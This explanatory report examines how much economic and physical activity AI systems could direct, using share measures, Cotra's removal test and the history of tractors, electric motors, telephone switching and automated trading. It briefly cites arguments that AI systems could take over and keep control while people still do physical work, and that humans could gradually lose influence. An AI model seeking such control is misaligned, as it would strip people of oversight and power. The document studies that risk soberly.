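# How much physical and economic activity could AI systems direct? Forecasts, models and the record of automation

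## What it means for AI to direct economic activity, and how to measure the share

An artificial intelligence (AI) system directs economic activity when it decides what work to do, how to do it, and which people, robots or other programs will do it. Software already makes some of these decisions. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes how ride-hailing and logistics companies use algorithmic management (software that assigns, monitors, rates or pays workers) to allocate and order jobs and set performance measures.

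Economists and AI researchers disagree about how much more of the economy such systems could direct, and how soon. Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. She writes there that for anyone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing its definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of the time until it arrives.

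The share of economic activity that AI directs matters for income, because most people live on wages. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a pathway in which general-purpose AI comes into wide use, people lose their paid jobs, and they can no longer afford what they need to survive. Whether the last step follows depends on who owns the machines and what governments do with the proceeds. The share also matters for political power. In 2025 Kulveit and colleagues argued that incentives within economies, cultures and states could pull each of them away from what people want, until people could no longer command resources or influence outcomes. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises that argument but adds that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems.

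If AI systems act against human interests, their dependence on human work gives people some protection against extinction. In a January 2026 post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra points out that AI systems that killed everyone would destroy themselves too, unless they could already run their own power plants, chip factories and mines. This dependence is weaker protection against loss of control, since Cotra also finds it plausible that AI systems could take over and stay in charge while people still did key physical jobs for them.

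### Directing, performing and owning

Directing means deciding what work to do, how to do it, and who will do it, whether a robot or a person then carries it out. Performing means doing the work, by hand, machine or software. Owning means having the legal claim to assets and what they earn, along with the right to replace whoever directs them.

In a hypothetical warehouse, software decides which shelf to empty, which order to pack next, and which worker or conveyor does each job. People do 70% of the handling and machines do 30%. Shareholders own everything, including the software. The AI share of this warehouse is near 100% if measured by who directs the work, 30% if measured by who performs it, and zero if measured by who owns the warehouse. A newspaper could report any of these figures as the extent to which "AI runs the warehouse", and a forecast that starts with one measure and ends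 with another will be wrong even if its arithmetic is correct.

Real arrangements separate the three in different ways. Many people seem to want AI to perform without directing. In the survey behind *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), participants often favoured letting AI do substantial parts of a task while a person kept oversight or the final decision. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models firms organised roughly this way, in which people state the intent, machines execute, and a small group of people answers for the results. In the model, that group shrinks and becomes overstretched. Without shared means of verification and properly priced liability, the modelled economy drifts towards very high measured activity with little human control over it. This result is theoretical, and the model also includes forces that counteract it, such as AI-based practice that rebuilds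 human expertise.

AI can also direct work that people carry out. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) call this "AI-directed human labour" and expect it to grow. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee discuss an extreme case in which people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI model tells them exactly what to do. Timothy B. Lee, who writes Understanding AI and is much more sceptical than Cotra, thinks this would be possible in principle a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. He hopes people would refuse to live that way.

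Owners can also keep formal authority after their effective influence has disappeared, a condition described in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026). This would happen at the warehouse if the shareholders kept the right to dismiss the software but nobody remained who could run the building without it.

Whether a share is "near 100%" depends on which decisions are counted. The software makes thousands of small decisions each day, but if decisions are weighted by their consequences, a manager who makes a few large ones, such as whether to promise same-day delivery or open a second site, might still direct most of the business. *The Agentic Economy* (Gondauri and Batiashvili, 2026) uses the term "human sovereignty" for an economy in which people need not perform every task but still set the goals and limits, interpret the exceptions and can override the system. On their account, a person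 who merely approves whatever the system proposes does not exercise this sovereignty.

### Three ways to count a share

Economists who study automation usually start from the task, a single piece of work that contributes to a product or service. An occupation is a bundle of tasks. A radiologist, for example, reads images, writes reports, talks to other doctors and signs the result. A machine may take over one of these tasks and leave the rest. The *task share* is the fraction of distinct tasks in production that machines or AI do. If the work in the imaginary warehouse consists of 50 tasks, and machines and software do 20 of them, the task share is 40%, even though people do most of the handling.

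Of the three measures, this one has the most detailed data. O\*NET, the United States' public catalogue of occupations, describes the work of 923 occupations in 18,796 task statements. *The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) used two language models to rate each statement on a four-level scale. At the first level, AI has no meaningful role. At the second, it assists a person who still does the task. At the third, partial delegation, an AI agent completes substantial steps alone, but a person must still do at least one essential step or correct the work before anyone uses it. At the fourth, full delegation, the person only assigns the task and accepts the result. After weighting by employment in 146 countries, the paper estimates that people could delegate 35.2% of the world's task time at least in part, and 2.5% in full. A person who rated 300 of the tasks without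 seeing the models' answers agreed with them closely (a kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

The gap between 35.2% and 2.5% shows how much the answer depends on what counts as handing work over. Both figures describe what publicly available AI agents could feasibly do in October 2026, regardless of what employers choose or the law allows. The paper refers to task time, but it weights each task by its importance and frequency within its occupation, and each occupation by its employment, so the figures are neither a plain count of tasks nor a direct measurement of hours. They also exclude robots, which largely explains why the partly delegable share is 48.7% in high-income countries and 22.5% in low-income ones, where more people farm, build and carry goods. Most important here, the scale measures how far AI can perform tasks. Even at its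 top level, a person chooses the task and accepts the outcome, so people could still direct all the work if the index reached 100%. The paper separately records cases in which law, licensing or liability requires a human signature.

The *value share* is the fraction of income or spending that goes to work done by machines or AI. If the warehouse spends $8 million a year on wages and $2 million on machines and software, its value share is 20%. For whole countries, the closest regularly published statistic is the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers. The remainder is a poor measure of AI's share because it combines income from software with income from buildings, land, patents and ordinary machinery. A fall in the labour share could have many causes, and national accounts don't record the work of AI systems separately.

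Machines' share of spending can fall even as they do more of the work. Whether it does depends largely on the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. It is the percentage by which the ratio of machine work to human work rises when machine work becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a firm spends half its budget on each, and the relative price of machine work then halves. With an elasticity of 2, the firm uses four times as much machine work per hour of human work as before, and the machines' share of spending rises from 50% to about 67%. With an elasticity of 0.5, it uses only about 1.4 times as much, and the machines' share falls to about 41%. Economists call inputs with an elasticity below one complements. Because machine and human work may be complements, a small value share is weak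 evidence that AI does little.

The *physical share* is the fraction of some physical quantity, such as energy, tonnes moved or hours of machine operation, that AI directs. In the warehouse it is 100% of the tonnes, since software chooses where each one goes. Of the three measures, only this one measures direction itself, but it has the worst data. Statisticians have good totals for electricity, freight and installed robots, but freight statistics do not record whether a dispatcher or a program planned the route. An estimate therefore has to combine a measured total with a judgement about who or what directed the activity.

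### Cotra's removal test

In *Six Milestones for AI Automation*, a 2026 post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes a test that doesn't require adding up tasks: how much would a sector's output fall if nobody could work in it any more? She writes that in every major sector the answer is, and always has been, 100%. Modern farms have seed drills and combine harvesters that medieval farmers lacked, but without people the machines would stand still and the crop would fail.

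She calls the first departure from that record *adequacy*, the point at which removing people causes a loss of less than 100% because machines can keep up some output alone, however slow and poor. *Parity* comes when removing the AI would reduce the sector's output more than removing the people would. People may still be better at many important parts of the work at that stage. At *supremacy*, removing the people raises output. Her example is chess, where a person paired with a strong program can still draw against another program by deferring to their partner on every move. The person contributes nothing, so anyone who wanted the most wins per dollar would leave them out.

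The loss from removing people and the loss from removing machines need not add up to 100%, so they can't always be read as the human and machine shares of production. In farming, Cotra estimates that yields would probably fall by well over 90% without machines, and they would fall by 100% without people. These losses add up to more than 190% because most of the harvest needs both a tractor and a driver, and so is counted in both. The losses would add up to exactly 100% if people and machines worked separate fields, and to less if there were enough spare capacity for either to bring in most of the harvest alone. A sector's output could therefore fall by nine-tenths without machines even if the sector is still far from adequacy.

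The thresholds are partly a matter of choice. Cotra had earlier defined "full automation" of AI research as the point at which dismissing the leading company's whole technical staff would slow progress by less than 25%, a number she calls pretty arbitrary. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), an essay on software engineering from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, sets the figure at about 5%. It also restates parity as the point at which dismissing all the people in a field would do less harm than going back to the AI of 2020. This is somewhat harder to satisfy than Cotra's version because it removes only the AI progress made since 2020. For physical industry, the essay allows a brief period to repurpose robots and factories. An allowance of this kind matters a great deal because a power station might run without staff for days but not for a year.

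The larger difficulty is that nobody tests whether AI systems can do research on their own. No company would hand its research to AI systems when they could barely manage it, so AI research could reach adequacy without anyone noticing. Cotra thinks it has not done so yet, and expects that agents left to themselves would get stuck within weeks, but she would not be totally shocked to learn that it had.

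An easier measure to follow may be the number of people the world's AI systems still need to keep running, which Cotra and Lee discuss. Cotra guesses that it is now in the tens of millions and thinks it more likely than not that it could be zero within ten years. She wants someone to map the whole chain of production and track the number over time. Lee expects it to stay high. He argues that specialised machines will take over 95% to 99% of many jobs and that firms will hire people for the rest, who will have to be on site, for example at a mine in Chile. If he is right, a sector with a task share of 99% could still lose all its output without its people, because everything else depends on the remaining tasks.

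### What the available indicators count

Gondauri and Batiashvili, by contrast, use only numbers that public institutions already report. They ask whether these data show the preconditions of an "agentic economy", in which people, AI agents and robots share economic action.

| Indicator | Reported value | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate AI investment | $252.3 billion (2024) | Money flowing into AI, including acquisitions and minority stakes |
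| EU enterprises using AI | 7.7% (2021), 20.0% (2025) | Firms with ten or more employees |
| OECD firms using AI | 8.7% (2023), 20.2% (2025) | Firms in countries with available data |
| Organisations using AI in at least one function | 78% (2024), 88% (2025) | Respondents to business surveys |
| Industrial robots in operation | 4,663,698 (2024) | Installed robots, however autonomous |
| Data-centre electricity | 415 TWh (2024), 945 TWh (2030, projected) | All computing, including storage and streaming |
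| Jobs created and displaced by 2030 | 170 million and 92 million (projected) | Gross flows in a World Economic Forum projection |

Unlike a thought experiment, these figures can be checked by anyone, and most of them can be updated every year. They also show changes that the removal test would miss, such as the rise in European adoption from 7.7% to 20.0%, because every sector involved stood at a 100% loss before and after. But the indicators measure inputs and spread. The paper distinguishes using an AI tool somewhere in a firm, integrating it into routine processes that people still control, and delegating the preparation, execution, checking or coordination of work to AI agents, robots or automated rules. Its adoption data capture mainly use and, in part, integration, and it states that they do not directly measure full delegation.

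Each approach would overlook something about the imaginary warehouse. In adoption statistics, it would count as one firm that uses AI, the same as an office where a single clerk drafts letters with a chatbot. Under the removal test, taking away the people stops 70% of the handling, and perhaps nearly all deliveries, because an order that nobody packs does not leave the building. This correctly shows that the business depends heavily on people, but not that software gives all of them their instructions. Cotra designed the test to find out when AI could do without people, and for that purpose a worker who takes instructions through an earpiece is as indispensable as one who plans her own work. Neither approach identifies the owner who could shut the system down.

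Gondauri and Batiashvili propose measures that come closer to capturing direction, for future studies of single industries. These measures include the percentage of AI-assisted decisions that a person reviews, how often people override the system, how often an automated decision is later reversed, and whether those affected can appeal. Banks, hospitals and logistics firms could extract much of this from their own records. But a reviewer who approves every proposal in two seconds raises the review rate as much as one who studies the file, and a low override rate could mean that the system is reliable or that the staff have stopped checking.

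Cotra's method could help with that ambiguity if it removed people's decisions but kept their labor. It would then measure how much output falls when everyone has to follow the software's instructions. A warehouse could try this for one night shift. If deliveries hold steady, the managers' interventions added little that night, regardless of what the review log records. If orders pile up, people were still directing more of the work than the job assignments suggested.

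## How quickly machines took over muscle power and manual tasks

Economic historians have measured several cases in which a new machine replaced an older way of working. Three of the best documented come from the United States, where tractors replaced horses and mules on farms, electric motors replaced steam power in factories, and automatic switches replaced the telephone operators who connected calls by hand. The data are poorer for a fourth case, industrial robots in car factories.

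The tractor has the fullest record. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) estimates that tractors accounted for 10.8% of the pulling power on American farms in 1920, 40.0% in 1930, 64.8% in 1940, 87.7% in 1950 and 96.6% in 1960, with animals making up the rest. These figures measure capacity, so a tractor that sat idle for most of the year counts in full.

In factories, electric motors replaced an earlier machine, the steam engine. Steam engines supplied around 80% of the power that drove factory machinery in 1900, according to Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983). Horsepower figures in Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment* put the share of electric motors at 4.5% in 1899 (0.5 million of 11.0 million horsepower), 55% in 1919 and 82% in 1929. Other estimates differ by a few points. Devine gives 78% for 1929, and Damron's *Gains from Factory Electrification*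 (2025) gives 10% for 1900 and 80% for 1930.

Telephone switching took the longest to automate. Almon Strowger invented an automatic switch in 1889, but AT&T, which came to run most American telephones, installed its first dial telephones only in 1919 (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021, *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*). Dial service covered 32% of its system by 1930 and 60% by 1940. AT&T converted the last of its system in 1978.

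| Change | What the share counts | Start | Midpoint | Near completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tractors replace animals on US farms | Pulling power available | 11% in 1920 | About 1934 | 90% in about 1952, 97% in 1960 |
| Electric motors replace steam drive in US factories | Horsepower of equipment | 4.5% in 1899 | 1917–18 | 82% in 1929 |
| Automatic switches replace AT&T's operators | AT&T's system with dial service | First dial telephones in 1919 | 1936–37 | Last local exchange in 1978 |
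| Robots replace manual work in car factories | Robots, but not their share of the work | First robot in 1961 | Not known | Not known |

The midpoints and the date when tractors reached 90% are interpolated from the published figures. Car making has no comparable dates because the usual statistics give the number of robots, in total or per 10,000 workers, but not the share of the work they do.

### The diffusion curve

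The share of work that a new machine does usually traces an S over time. It rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the last users change over. Economists often describe this with a logistic curve, which is easiest to understand through odds. If tractors supply 20% of the power and animals 80%, the odds of tractor power are 20 to 80, or 0.25. On a logistic curve these odds grow by the same percentage every year. If *s* is the share and *t* the year, then

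ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) = *k*(*t* − *t*₀)

where *t*₀ is the year in which the share reaches one half and *k*, the rate constant, sets the speed.

Diffusion time is the number of years a technology takes to go from 10% to 90% of its eventual share. Over that period the odds rise 81-fold, from 1/9 to 9. If they grow exponentially at rate *k*, the diffusion time is ln(81)/*k*, or about 4.39/*k*. For a diffusion time of 30 years, *k* is 0.146 per year, and the odds double about every 4.7 years.

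The odds of tractor power rose from 0.121 in 1920 (10.8 to 89.2) to 28.4 in 1960 (96.6 to 3.4). This roughly 235-fold increase over 40 years gives a *k* of 0.136, a diffusion time of 32 years and a doubling of the odds about every five years. Interpolation gives nearly the same diffusion time, since tractors passed 10% just before 1920 and 90% around 1952. For electric motors, the same odds calculation from 1899 to 1929 gives a diffusion time of 29 years.

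The curve also has long tails. With a diffusion time of 30 years, a technology takes about 16 years to go from 1% to 10%, and another 16 to go from 90% to 99%. AT&T's slow conversion of its last exchanges fits this pattern. A logistic curve through the company's figures for 1930 and 1940 has a diffusion time of 38 years and reaches 99% in about 1976, two years before the conversion ended. But the same curve reaches 10% in 1917, before AT&T had any dial telephones, so it describes the end of the conversion better than the start.

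The curve did less well as a forecasting tool. If fitted to the tractor figures for 1920 and 1930, it would have predicted that tractors would reach 90% in about 1945, seven years too early. If fitted in 1909 to the previous ten years of factory data, it would have predicted that electric motors would reach 90% by about 1926, but they had 73% in 1925. The Great Depression accounts for much of the error for tractors. The odds had doubled about every four years in the 1920s but took nearly seven years to double in the 1930s. The curve assumes that the odds keep doubling at the same rate, which the early data can't guarantee. A forecaster also has to guess the eventual share, without knowing in advance whether it will be close to 100%.

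Machines' share of power can rise faster than the old sources disappear. Total pulling power on American farms grew from 23.5 million horsepower in 1920 to 89.3 million in 1960, while animal power fell from 21.0 million to 3.0 million. If farmers had kept all their 1920 horses and mules and added the same tractors, the tractors' share of pulling power in 1960 would still have been about 80%, so most of the rise in their share came from added power.

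### Wages, better tractors and old horses

Farming with horses took a lot of human labour. Olmstead and Rhode cite official estimates that tractors saved about 940 million hours of field work and another 760 million hours of animal care in 1944, compared with 1917–21. Horses were therefore most attractive while farm labour was cheap. Real farm wages barely moved between 1910 and about 1930, fell by half in the next four years, and doubled between 1940 and 1950.

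Manuelli and Seshadri, in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, test whether wages and improvements in tractors are enough to explain the slow spread of tractors. In their model, farmers can rent any quantity of land, horses or tractors, nobody lacks credit or information, and everyone picks the most profitable combination. From historical prices, wages and interest rates, they calculate how many tractors farmers would have wanted each year. The results closely match the actual number of tractors, including its S-shaped growth. The model produces about 30% too few tractors in the late 1950s if wages are held at their 1910 level, and far too few in every decade if tractor quality is held at its 1910 level.

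The predictions of Manuelli and Seshadri's model depend on how easily farmers could replace horses with tractors. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of about 5.5 between tractor and horse services, which makes the two close substitutes. The model severely underpredicts the number of tractors when all its elasticities are set to one.

These results are good evidence that farmers were not irrationally slow to buy the tractors on offer. They are weaker evidence that nothing delayed the development of better tractors, because the model takes the tractor's gradual improvement as given. The model also adjusts overall farm productivity each year to match historical total output, which makes a good fit easier to get.

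Tractors improved over decades. The first petrol models could plough, but they could not work between rows of growing crops or power a machine towed behind them. The McCormick-Deering Farmall of 1924 could do both. Rubber tyres, which one manufacturer introduced on its new models in 1932, made tractors useful for hauling and for moving between distant fields. General-purpose machines like the Farmall rose from 38% of tractor sales in 1935 to 85% in 1940. Until then, most farmers who bought a tractor still needed horses for some work, and about four-fifths of farms with tractors in 1940 also kept draft animals. *Scale versus scope in the diffusion of new technology*, a 2018 article on the farm tractor, treats the tractor's spread as growth in the number of uses as well as users.

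Olmstead and Rhode reach a compatible result with a different method. They compare states between 1920 and 1959 to try to explain the rise in the odds that a farm had a tractor. Larger farms account for about 8% of the rise, and the falling cost of tractors and fuel relative to wages accounts for another 22%. Most of the rest is associated with the passage of time, which they use as a proxy for factors they could not measure directly, such as the spread of information and improvements in the machines.

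Farm horses and mules also slowed mechanization because the existing animals had years of work left. Olmstead and Rhode use the ratio of the price of a grown horse to the cost of raising one. When this ratio fell in the early 1920s, breeders cut back sharply. A lasting 10% fall reduced the number of foals per adult animal by roughly 7% to 9%. By 1931 breeders were producing only about half the foals needed to replace the existing stock, but the older animals kept working. The average age of farm horses and mules rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12.5 in 1935.

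By the mid-1920s, horses made up only 15% to 30% of new investment in farm power, though they still supplied most of the existing power. Farmers had largely chosen machines by then, 25 years or more before machines reached 90% of capacity. Purchases therefore reveal a transition earlier than the equipment already in use does.

The two pairs of economists disagree about how much horse prices mattered. Olmstead and Rhode argue that cheap horses and cheap feed kept animals competitive for longer, especially in the South. In a group of southern states where only 1.3% of farms had tractors in 1925, horse prices had halved in five years, partly because northern farms and cities needed fewer animals. Caterpillar dealers in California shipped horses they had taken as trade-ins to southern buyers. Manuelli and Seshadri find that holding horse prices at their 1910 level makes hardly any difference,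 because the purchase price was a small part of the cost of using a horse. But their test changes only that price, while Olmstead and Rhode's argument also relies on cheap feed, and feed was the largest expense. The test also uses national totals, which can hide a delay in one region.

### Rebuilding the workplace

A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine. It turned long iron or steel shafts that ran along the ceiling of every floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The shafts and belts ran all day, however few machines were in use. If the engine or a main shaft broke, a whole room or the whole factory stopped.

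In the first electric factories, owners replaced the steam engine with a large motor and left the shafts and belts in place. In one Connecticut textile mill that Devine describes, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. Owners who already had an efficient steam engine gained little from switching, and ETHW's *How They Won the Market Electric Motors in Competition with Steam Engines* notes that electricity could hardly compete there on energy costs alone. Electricity had to offer these owners something that steam could not easily provide.

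That advantage came when engineers began using electricity to distribute power inside the building. In the next arrangement, called group drive, a smaller motor turned a short shaft for a group of machines, so one group could run while the rest of the factory stood idle. In the last arrangement, unit drive, each machine had its own motor. Factories could then remove the shafts and no longer had to place machines in rows beneath them.

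The productivity figures fit this account. Output per hour of factory work grew by 1.3% a year before 1919 and by 3.1% a year afterwards. Output per unit of capital had fallen for forty years before rising by about half between 1919 and 1929. The acceleration began around the time that electric motors came to supply more than half of factory power, well after the first electric drives of the 1880s. The timing does not prove that electricity caused all of the acceleration, but Devine also draws on engineers and factory owners of the period, who thought better organisation mattered more than the energy saved. The economic historian Paul David made the case widely known in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). As Feigenbaum and Gross summarise this research, technologies with many uses may show their full effect only after firms make other changes to go with them.

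Motor-driven line shafts were uncommon by the end of the First World War, but some older plants kept them until the 1960s despite the redesign's success.

AT&T is a useful test of how much organisation matters because it lacked many of the usual obstacles to automation. It was enormous, had access to capital, knew about automatic switches and made its own equipment. It also had a strong reason to change, because manual switching became harder as the network grew. The number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of subscribers, so 45,000 subscribers have more than a billion possible pairs. Operators in large cities had to reach more positions on the switchboard and remember more exchange names, and AT&T worried that it would run out of suitable young women to hire.

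Early trials of automatic telephone switches disappointed AT&T because manual service was already fast and accurate. The company did not begin advising its local subsidiaries to install the switches in large cities until 1917. Its engineers expected them to reduce the need for operators by 70% to 80%.

Besides connecting calls, operators timed them, wrote billing tickets, looked up numbers and dealt with faults. AT&T had to find another way to do each of these jobs. Callers in large cities also asked for an exchange by name before giving a four-digit number, which was impossible on a dial that had only digits. AT&T put letters beside the digits so that callers could dial the start of the exchange's name. It also had to rewire exchanges, print new directories, teach the public to dial and ask regulators to approve new prices.

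Feigenbaum and Gross conclude that even a narrow task can be hard to automate if many other tasks depend on it. They give a different reason why conversion continued for decades after the first installations. Automatic switching saved the most where manual switching was most complicated, so it did little for small rural telephone exchanges. AT&T converted these as the equipment improved or the local market grew. The Depression and the Second World War also slowed conversion, but neither lasted long enough to explain the delay.

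AT&T was a regulated monopoly, so its experience is a limited guide to how other firms behaved. A company with competitors might have automated sooner. Feigenbaum and Gross reply that regulators let AT&T earn a return on capital, which should have encouraged it to buy machines. Some independent telephone companies did adopt automatic switches earlier, particularly in small rural exchanges that struggled to staff a switchboard around the clock.

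The slow pace did not protect the operators who were in the job when the switches came. A companion study, *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024), compares cities that converted at different times between 1920 and 1940. It finds that later groups of young women were as likely to have work as before, because clerical and service jobs grew. But ten years after their city converted, the existing operators were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or to have stopped working.

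Robots have spread unevenly across the tasks within car factories. General Motors put the first industrial robot to work in 1961, unloading hot metal castings. Robots later took over most of the spot welding of car bodies, which repeats the same movement in the same place thousands of times. People still do much of the final assembly, which involves flexible parts such as cables and trim. A factory with hundreds of robots can still need a large workforce for the tasks robots do badly, just as a farm with a tractor in 1940 could still need a horse.

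### Whether diffusion has sped up

A diffusion time of about 30 years is not unusual. Manuelli and Seshadri cite a study of 265 innovations, most of which took between 15 and 30 years to go from 10% to 90% adoption, and another study of 21 innovations that gives a figure of 15 years. Some of their examples suggest that newer technologies spread faster. Steam locomotives took 54 years, and the diesels that replaced them took 25.

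The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They estimated in 2010 that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, and that the delay was shorter for newer technologies. Their figure measures how long a technology takes to arrive in a country, not how long it then takes to do most of the work. The first delay could shrink while the second stayed the same.

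Differences in adoption speed between technologies of the same period can also be larger than the trend. American farmers adopted hybrid corn while they were still replacing their horses, but it took only 4 to 12 years to go from 10% to 90% adoption. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that it required no dramatic change in farming practice. A farmer could plant different seed in the same field, whereas AT&T had to change its billing, its directories and its customers' habits. How much else has to change may therefore predict adoption speed better than the date of the invention.

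Measured by number of users, generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, has spread very quickly. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that people adopted AI faster than they adopted the personal computer, and that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, but adoption probably remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

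These are counts of users, which can differ greatly from the share of work done. In 1950 only 47% of American farms had a tractor, yet tractors supplied 88% of the pulling power. Larger farms had bought tractors first, and some farmers without one hired a neighbour who had one. The tractor's diffusion time was about 40 years when measured by the number of farms, eight years longer than when measured by power.

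With generative AI the gap is probably reversed, and the share of people who use it is far larger than the share of work it does. A tractor was a large purchase that made sense only with plenty of work for it to do. Anyone with a telephone can try a chatbot, and a person who asks one question a week counts as a user just like a programmer who relies on it all day. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño's estimate that people could fully delegate only 2.5% of the world's task time to current AI agents supports this view.

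On a logistic curve, a technology that does 1% of some kind of work will do half of it after slightly more than one diffusion time. That would take about 31 years if AI spread through work as electric motors and tractors did, and about four if it spread as hybrid corn did in the fastest cases. The quick growth in AI users is not enough to tell which estimate is closer, because it mostly shows that AI is easy to try.

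AI may spread quickly in some uses and slowly in others. It can fit into some existing jobs with little disruption, as when a bank uses it to flag suspicious payments. Other uses, like the telephone switch, require a new system around them. Earlier machines such as the tractor and the telephone switch could not improve their own designs or revise the procedures around them, but AI systems that write software and plan work may be able to do part of the redesign that took people decades. If so, past diffusion times would overestimate how long AI will take to spread, except where delays come from old buildings, regulators or customers' habits.

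### Power without direction

These transitions reduced the need for human labour, but people stayed in control. The number of farm workers in the United States fell from 11.7 million in 1910 to 6.0 million in 1960, and Olmstead and Rhode attribute at least a quarter of the decline to the tractor. The remaining farmers had far more power available, and they still decided what to plant and when to plough, as they had with horses. Factory managers chose what to produce whether a steam engine or a motor turned the machines. The telephone switch came closest to an exception because it selected the path for each call, but it followed fixed rules and connected the number the caller had dialled.

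Tractors supplied 97% of the pulling power on American farms in 1960, but they all needed drivers. Although the record of mechanization is therefore a guide to how fast machines can take over physical work, it is a poor guide to how fast they can take over decisions.

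## How quickly machines took over control and decisions

In some fields, machines have taken over decisions as well as physical work. Trading programs decide when to buy shares and at what price, and driverless trains and taxis decide when to brake. These fields are the closest precedents for AI that directs economic activity, although much of their software follows fixed rules and is not AI in the modern sense.

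| Field | Decisions that moved to machines | Who sets the goal | Who can step in | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share trading | Whether and when to place an order, its price and its size | The trading firm, through its strategy and risk limits | The firm, the exchange, and any broker whose access the firm uses | The firm. In the EU, a broker that lends out its access also answers for trades made through it |
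| Airliners | Holding course, height and speed, finding position, monitoring engines | The airline and the captain | Either pilot, at any moment | The airline, towards its passengers |
| Driverless metros | Starting, braking, opening doors, keeping trains apart | The operator, through the timetable | Control-room staff | The operator |
| Consumer credit | Whether to lend, and often how much and at what rate | The lender | Loan officers, and in the EU often the applicant, who can ask for a human review | Mainly the lender |
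| Driverless taxis | Steering, speed, route, where to wait between rides | The passenger picks the destination, the company the service area | Remote staff, the passenger (by asking the car to pull over), regulators | Mainly the company that runs the cars |

People or companies still set the goal and answer for the damage in all five fields. How fast the other decisions moved varied enormously.

### Share trading

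The quickest change came in share trading, where machines came to make most American trades within about a decade. High-frequency trading, in which a firm's computers place and cancel large numbers of orders within fractions of a second, emerged in the early and mid-2000s. The Congressional Research Service's 2014 report *High-Frequency Trading* cites estimates that firms trading this way carried out as much as two-thirds of American share trades between 2008 and 2011, and about half after that. *High Frequency Trading* (Miller and Shorter, 2016) puts the figure at roughly 55% of American share volume and 40% of European.

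The European figures are less certain. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA, collected data from 52 trading venues and found that high-frequency trading made up around 60% of share volume in 2018 and 2019 (ESMA (2021)). But its first study had found 24% to 43% of the value traded in May 2013, depending on the method (summarised by the law firm CMS in *ESMA* (2014)). Some of the apparent growth could come from the way ESMA counted.

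The Congressional Research Service lists three actions by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) among the changes that seem to have encouraged high-frequency trading. The SEC set rules for electronic trading venues in 1998, ordered exchanges to quote prices in decimals in 2000, and in 2005 adopted rules to stop brokers from trading at a worse price than another venue offered. Once the exchanges were electronic, a firm could also replace a trader with a program without changing anyone else's work, which AT&T could not do with its operators.

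Other markets followed at different speeds. Between 2012 and 2014, automated systems were on at least one side of nearly 80% of the trading volume in American currency futures, but only 38% in agricultural futures. These figures overstate the machines' role because they include trades with a program on only one side. At 80%, programs may be making as little as 40% of the decisions to buy or sell. Almost no European bond trading used algorithms until mid-2019, but then programs handled about 80% of it in a single quarter. People still made around 70% of derivatives trades without algorithms at the end of that year.

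Under EU law, a trade is algorithmic if a computer sets any one feature of the order, such as its timing, price or size. This applies even where people intervene in the process, according to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*. A fund manager who decides to sell a million shares and lets a program split up the order is thus in the same category as a firm whose program decided to sell. The legal definition of high-frequency trading is stricter because it requires the system to act without human intervention on individual orders. The 60% figure is therefore a reasonable measure of how many decisions about single orders passed to machines, though people still choose the strategy.

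High-frequency traders handled a large part of trading but never earned much relative to the volume. One research firm estimated that their American revenues fell from about $7.2 billion in 2009 to $1.3 billion in 2014, while they still made around half of all trades. Competition between similar programs had driven down the profit on each share traded.

Automated trading left people less time to intervene when something went wrong. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by nearly 1,000 points within minutes and then quickly recovered. US regulators concluded that high-frequency trading had not caused the fall but might have made it worse. In 2012 faulty software at the broker Knight Capital sent out a flood of unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. It was clear who was liable, but no one stopped the program in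 time to prevent the loss.

No person can approve each order at that speed, so supervision now happens before and after trading. EU rules require firms to tell regulators that they use algorithms, to test them, and to have a "kill" function that shuts them off. In February 2026 ESMA (2026) gave national supervisors further guidance on these controls and on the growing use of AI in trading. The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) found that algorithms had improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, though some types might worsen periods of stress, when people would most want to intervene.

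### Aircraft, trains and loans

Airliners changed over a much longer period. Lawrence Sperry demonstrated an autopilot in 1914, but a long-distance airliner of the late 1940s could still have five people on the flight deck: two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Better radios, navigation computers and automatic engine monitoring gradually eliminated the other three jobs. New airliners of the early 1980s, such as the Boeing 767, needed only two pilots.

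The crew has stayed at two for the forty years since, even though the autopilot does nearly all of the flying and pilots on a typical flight steer by hand for only a few minutes around take-off and landing. Pilots are still required on board to deal with rare failures and take responsibility for the flight. In 2025 the EU's aviation safety agency concluded that nobody could yet show that leaving one pilot alone at the controls during the cruise would be as safe as having two.

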